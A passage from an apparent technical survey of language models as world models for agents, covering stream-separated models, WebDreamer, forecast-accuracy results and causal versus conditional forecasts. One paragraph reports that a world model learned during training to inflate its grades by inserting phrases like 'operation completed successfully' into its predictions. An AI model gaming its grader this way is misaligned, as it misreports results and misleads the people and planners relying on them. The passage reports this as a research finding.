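where yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ is the token in stream h at step t. Tokens at the same step can't influence each other, so the game becomes fair. The model can also read while it writes. In one of their examples, a user describes mixing cleaning products, and the model interrupts with a warning before the user has finished.

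This design changes the first part of the definition more than adding actions does. The streams still use the same words, but each token is marked with its stream, and the model can't write an observation into an input stream, even without a stop token. It can still write a made-up result in its own reasoning stream, and a developer can still insert text into an output stream. Su and colleagues report that the separation makes models more resistant to instructions hidden in their input, but this tests whether a model follows instructions, not what it treats as true.

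The other two parts remain. Every stream can draw on the model's earlier output, and one network processes them all. The formula contains a factor for each of the model's own tokens, as the formula for a single sequence does, so an ideal predictor would still condition on them. Whether it did so correctly would depend on what it had learned from the training data about the writer of the output streams.

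Su and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they made their training data. Few real conversations exist in this format, so they had language models convert ordinary ones. A model doing the conversion can see the whole conversation, so it might have the assistant refer to port 8080 ten words before the user mentions it. A model trained on that example would learn that its early guesses predict what the user is about to say.

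They therefore had another language model check each piece of assistant text and discard examples that used information from later user tokens. They also generated some conversations directly as tables, one row at a time, so the writing model could not draw on later rows. Neither precaution stops the writing model from using facts from outside the conversation that the trained model may lack.

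## Predicting the result of an action before taking it

Before carrying out a model's call, some scaffolds list several possible actions, ask a language model what each would lead to, and choose the one with the best predicted result. This is most useful for actions an agent can't undo, such as submitting an order.

### Planning by simulated outcomes

RAP, a method from 2023, treated a language model as a world model and searched over imagined sequences of actions. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied the idea to websites with a program called WebDreamer. In simplified form, it works like this:

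```
repeat:
    page = screenshot of the current web page
    candidates = several actions sampled from the model, given the task and page
    candidates = those the model considers relevant to the task
    for each action in candidates:
        repeat a few times:
            forecast = the model's description of how the action would change the page
            grade = 1 if the forecast completes the task,
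                    0.5 if it is on the right track, 0 if it is not
        score[action] = average grade
    carry out the action with the highest score
until the model chooses to stop, the run hits its step limit,
      or the model repeats an action more than three times
```

A language model also assigns the grades. The grading prompt includes the user's goal, but the forecasting prompt contains only the page, any earlier changes to it and the proposed action.

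The table gives success rates in percent. Gu and colleagues made Dreamer-7B by training the small model Qwen2-VL-7B to predict how web pages change.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Forecasts by GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Forecasts by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
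| Forecasts by Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Trying actions on the site and backtracking | 26.2 | – | – |

The gain in the last column is five tasks. When Gu and colleagues removed the forecasts and had the model grade the candidate actions directly, most of the improvement on a set of shopping tasks disappeared, so the forecasts themselves helped. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as an agent without simulation. Backtracking on the site took nine to twelve times as long, and real websites often don't allow it.

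Looking two or three steps ahead helped less than looking one step ahead. The model tended to imagine next actions that suited the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them, so every candidate action seemed to lead to a good result. Self-delusion could add to this error. In ordinary text, a person who clicks "Add to cart" is on a page that has that button, so the model may treat its own imagined click as evidence that the button exists.

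### How accurate the forecasts are

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as world models in five text environments. A forecast counted as correct only if it matched the environment's reply exactly and correctly predicted whether the agent had completed the task. The figures are percentages.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning |
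|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (a simulated shop) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The TextWorld scores underestimate understanding, because different wordings can describe the same situation. Fine-tuning made a small model much more accurate than a larger one that only had examples in its prompt.

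Small prediction errors add up over a task. In WebShop, GPT-4o succeeded in 29% of tasks when it acted in the real environment. It succeeded in 17% when it planned its actions inside the fine-tuned model and Li and colleagues replayed them in the real environment.

Li and colleagues also used the world model to check one irreversible step, buying an item in WebShop. The agent first simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the simulation predicted success. With up to four checks per task, the success rate rose from 29% to 34% for GPT-4o, from 51% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With up to fifty, GPT-4o reached 37%, but the gains for the other two shrank to a percentage point or less. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and therefore its behaviour.

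The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents larger world models for seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web pages and phones. The team reports that these models outperform existing frontier models on its own benchmark. Factual accuracy remained their weakest point throughout reinforcement learning. A language model graded most of the predictions during this training, and the world model learned to raise its grades by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into them. The team added checks against this, because a planner that relied on such predictions would choose whichever action the world model described as successful.

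The benchmark takes its actions from records of capable agents doing tasks. Bad actions are less common in these records, but a planner also has to predict their results so that it can reject them.

### Forecasting the result of a repair

When a scaffold queries the network about the result of each action on a list, each query is about the effect of an intervention. But the network has learned a conditional probability, that of what usually follows an action when people choose to take it.

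In the disk-repair example from the section on joint models, this led a planner to skip a useful repair. The table applies the same invented rates to 10,000 machines. The first two rows show the engineers' records, and the last two show what would happen if a program chose for every machine.

| | Failing disks | Healthy disks | Machines that lose data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers ran the repair | 400 | 95 | 80 | 16.2% |
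| Engineers did not run it | 100 | 9,405 | 50 | 0.5% |
| A program repairs every machine | 500 | 9,500 | 100 | 1.0% |
| A program repairs none | 500 | 9,500 | 250 | 2.5% |

The two forecasts for the repair are

P(loss | repair) = 80 / 495 = 16.2%

P(loss | do(repair)) = 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0% = 1.0%

A model that had learned the records perfectly would answer 16.2% if its prompt contained only the command, and 0.5% for doing nothing.

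### Who chose the recorded actions

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that one network can learn from the same records both to choose actions and to predict their results, and that which of these it does depends on what comes first in the text. Whether a planner can rely on its predictions depends on what the people or programs in those records knew.

| World model | Who chose the actions | What they may have known that the model doesn't see | Results left out of the data |
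|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-7B | A program, partly at random | Almost nothing | Failed interactions |
| The models of Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Almost nothing | None |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Agents and people | The user's request, and what the people knew | Some failed attempts, and screens that didn't change |

In the second row, GPT-4o generated private reasoning that is not in the world model's input. But it based that reasoning on text that is in the input, so the conditional forecast is also the correct forecast for an intervention.

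World models trained only on GPT-4o's records can still fail on actions that GPT-4o rarely took. In SciWorld, plans that the weaker GPT-4o-mini made inside such a model succeeded in the actual environment about half as often (a ratio of 0.49) as GPT-4o-mini did when acting there directly. Training the world model on the same amount of data from four different agents raised that ratio to 0.81, but lowered the ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.92 to 0.82.

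The third row is closer to the repair example. The Qwen team's data include public recordings of terminal sessions, and the people recorded may have known things about their machines that never appeared on the screen. The training format has a field for the machine's starting state, but it has a field for the request the agent was working on only in search tasks. If a user had written that a server kept crashing, the agent's repair command would be evidence of the crashes for a model that wasn't given the message.

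Filtering training data by result causes another error. The Qwen team removed steps in which the screen didn't change, mostly because slow responses had caused these steps and training on them taught the model to copy the previous screen. But some clicks really do nothing. If a button works on 70% of clicks and the data contain only those clicks, the model learns that the button always works.

### Asking in the agent's history or in a fresh context

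A scaffold can put the request for a forecast at the end of the agent's history, or in a new prompt that omits the agent's reasons for considering the action. All three systems in the table omit these reasons. This prevents the agent's guesses from influencing the forecast, but it can also hide that nobody has diagnosed a fault.

Suppose an agent wrote "the disk is probably failing" without checking it. A model that treated this as an engineer's diagnosis might raise its estimated probability of a failing disk to 80%. The table shows what an ideal predictor would then forecast, compared with the forecasts from two fresh prompts.

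| What the model reads | Loss after the repair | Loss without the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh prompt with only the choice, which it takes for an engineer's | 16.2% | 0.5% |
| The agent's guess, which it takes for a diagnosis, and a note that a program listed both options | 16% | 40% |
| A fresh prompt with a note that a program listed both options without inspecting the disk | 1.0% | 2.5% |

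The two errors have opposite effects. Mistaking the command for an engineer's makes the repair look harmful, because the model changes its belief about the disk separately for each option. Mistaking the guess for a diagnosis changes that belief equally for both options and makes the repair look too valuable. If the repair also took the server offline, and the owner considered that as bad as a 5% chance of losing data, the agent should leave the disk alone, but mistaking the guess for a diagnosis would lead it to run the repair.

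A fresh prompt should therefore keep what the agent has observed and what its earlier commands changed, leave out its guesses, and state where the candidate action came from. The recommendation to state the action's source comes from the theory, and none of these studies tested whether a model adjusts its forecasts correctly when given that information.

### Describing the state

Stating the hidden fact removes the problem. If the prompt includes the fact that the disk is failing, the forecasts are 20% with the repair and 50% without it, no matter who chose the command.

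The prompt has to include everything the engineers based their choice on that also affects the result, and a partial description may not be enough. Suppose a health check flags 90% of failing disks and 5% of healthy ones, and the prompt says that it flagged this disk. The engineers in the records knew the disk's true condition about as well as before and didn't rely on the check. Among flagged machines in the records, 19.7% of the ones they repaired lost data, compared with 8.0% of the ones they didn't. The planner would still skip the repair, even though repairing a randomly chosen flagged machine would lower its risk of data loss from 24.3% to 9.7%.

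World models are often tested with more information than an agent could give them. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues provided a full description of the starting state. In ALFWorld this includes the contents of closed drawers, which an agent deciding which drawer to open couldn't put in its prompt. Accuracy was highest in those two environments, though they also follow simpler rules than a shop does.

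### Randomised actions

Engineers could instead collect records in which the action was chosen at random. If a program repaired a random half of the 10,000 machines, about 1.0% of that half would lose data, compared with 2.5% of the other half. The conditional probabilities in such records are the correct forecasts for an intervention.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, give a formula for cases where the chance of acting varies from one decision to the next but the software records it:

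effect = (1/N) Σₜ [Aₜ · Yₜ / eₜ − (1 − Aₜ) · Yₜ / (1 − eₜ)]

Here Aₜ is 1 if the program took the action and 0 otherwise, Yₜ is the result, and eₜ is the probability of taking the action given the history. If a program ran the repair with probability 0.02, each repaired machine would count fifty times, to make up for how few machines are repaired.

A language model agent's logs can meet these conditions. The scaffold can record the model's probability for each command it sampled, and the random draw doesn't depend on the state of the disk. But a command with a probability of one in a million would need a weight of a million, so the logs would provide little information about commands the agent almost never uses.

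Using a drastic command at random also means running it on many machines that don't need it. To measure the repair's 1.5-percentage-point benefit to within about half a point, with 95% confidence, engineers would need roughly 10,500 machines and would repair a random half of them. Nearly all of those repairs would be on healthy disks.

The resulting estimate would also be only an average. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an action that works 30% of the time by chance produces the same records as one that always works in a hidden condition present 30% of the time. Telling these apart requires a way to bring about the condition or detect it.

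Dreamer-7B was trained on actions that were fairly close to random. A program took more than three million actions on web pages, mostly clicks. It favoured common kinds of action and newly visible buttons, but it had no private knowledge, such as whether an item was in stock. Training on these data raised success rates by four to five percentage points over the original Qwen2-VL-7B. Randomness may not be the reason, because the model also got a lot of practice at predicting web pages. A fair test would compare it with a model trained on as many clicks by people pursuing their own goals.

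### Records of experiments in the prompt

A scaffold could also give the model records of controlled trials and have it infer the effects of each action. Zhang and colleagues tested a task of this kind with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Each prompt described a made-up system and two controlled trials of every action, using names that gave no hint of the answer. It ended with a yes-or-no question about which variable an action directly changes or the delay before the change. The scores are balanced accuracies, where guessing scores 0.5.

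| Source of the answer | New systems | New names | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own yes or no | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| A classifier that reads the model's final activations | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| A classifier that sees the question but not the trials | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| A fixed rule that compares the trials | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On new systems and new names, the model's answers were worse than those of a classifier that never saw the trials. When the delays changed, that classifier was always wrong, and the model scored 0.417, which is also below chance. The model's activations contained more of the information than its answers did, but a classifier trained on the activations did little better than chance when the delays changed.

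The fixed rule, however, accepted 94% of the false cases in which one variable merely copied another, as a warning light copies the state of a disk. A further check reduced this to about 6%.

In a second experiment, the model chose its own trials. It recorded about 92 false causal claims per run with an ordinary prompt and 82 with a prompt about causes. When software compared the trials and admitted only the claims that passed, 2 to 6 false claims remained. For a small model like this one, having a program do the comparison prevents far more false claims than asking the model to think causally. The first experiment contained only controlled trials, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell an experiment from a record of what engineers chose to do.

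### Checking forecasts against real results

Real observations can correct a forecast before its errors build up. In Li and colleagues' WebShop simulation, GPT-4o's plans at first worked in the real shop about 56% as often as its direct actions did. When the simulation started from real search results, the plans worked nearly as often as the direct actions.

An agent only sees the results of actions it takes. The planner in the repair example never runs the repair, so its forecast of 16.2% is never tested. Its forecast of 0.5% for doing nothing would turn out too low, since 2.5% of the machines would lose data. This error could reveal that something is wrong with the model, but not that the repair would have helped. To learn that, someone has to try the rejected action occasionally, or try it on a copy.

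Trying an action on a full copy of the environment is better than any forecast from records, because the copy includes the particular machine's hidden state. Software can copy a database or a virtual machine, but not a worn disk.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that can process images the option of trying moves in a copy of the environment before acting. The tasks involved navigation, robots and puzzles. Most models did worse on average with this tool than without it, except those in the GPT-5 family. Many rarely used it, and those that did often misread the result or acted on it inconsistently. Accurate predictions of an action's result were therefore not enough to improve most models' decisions.

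Qian and colleagues added simulated results to the same history as real ones. Their algorithm labels each entry by whether the action happened in the copy of the environment or in the real one, and the agent has to use that label to tell whether a box has moved or would move if it took the action. WebDreamer avoids mixing forecasts with real results by discarding the forecasts after each step. Its next prompt contains a new screenshot and the action it just took.
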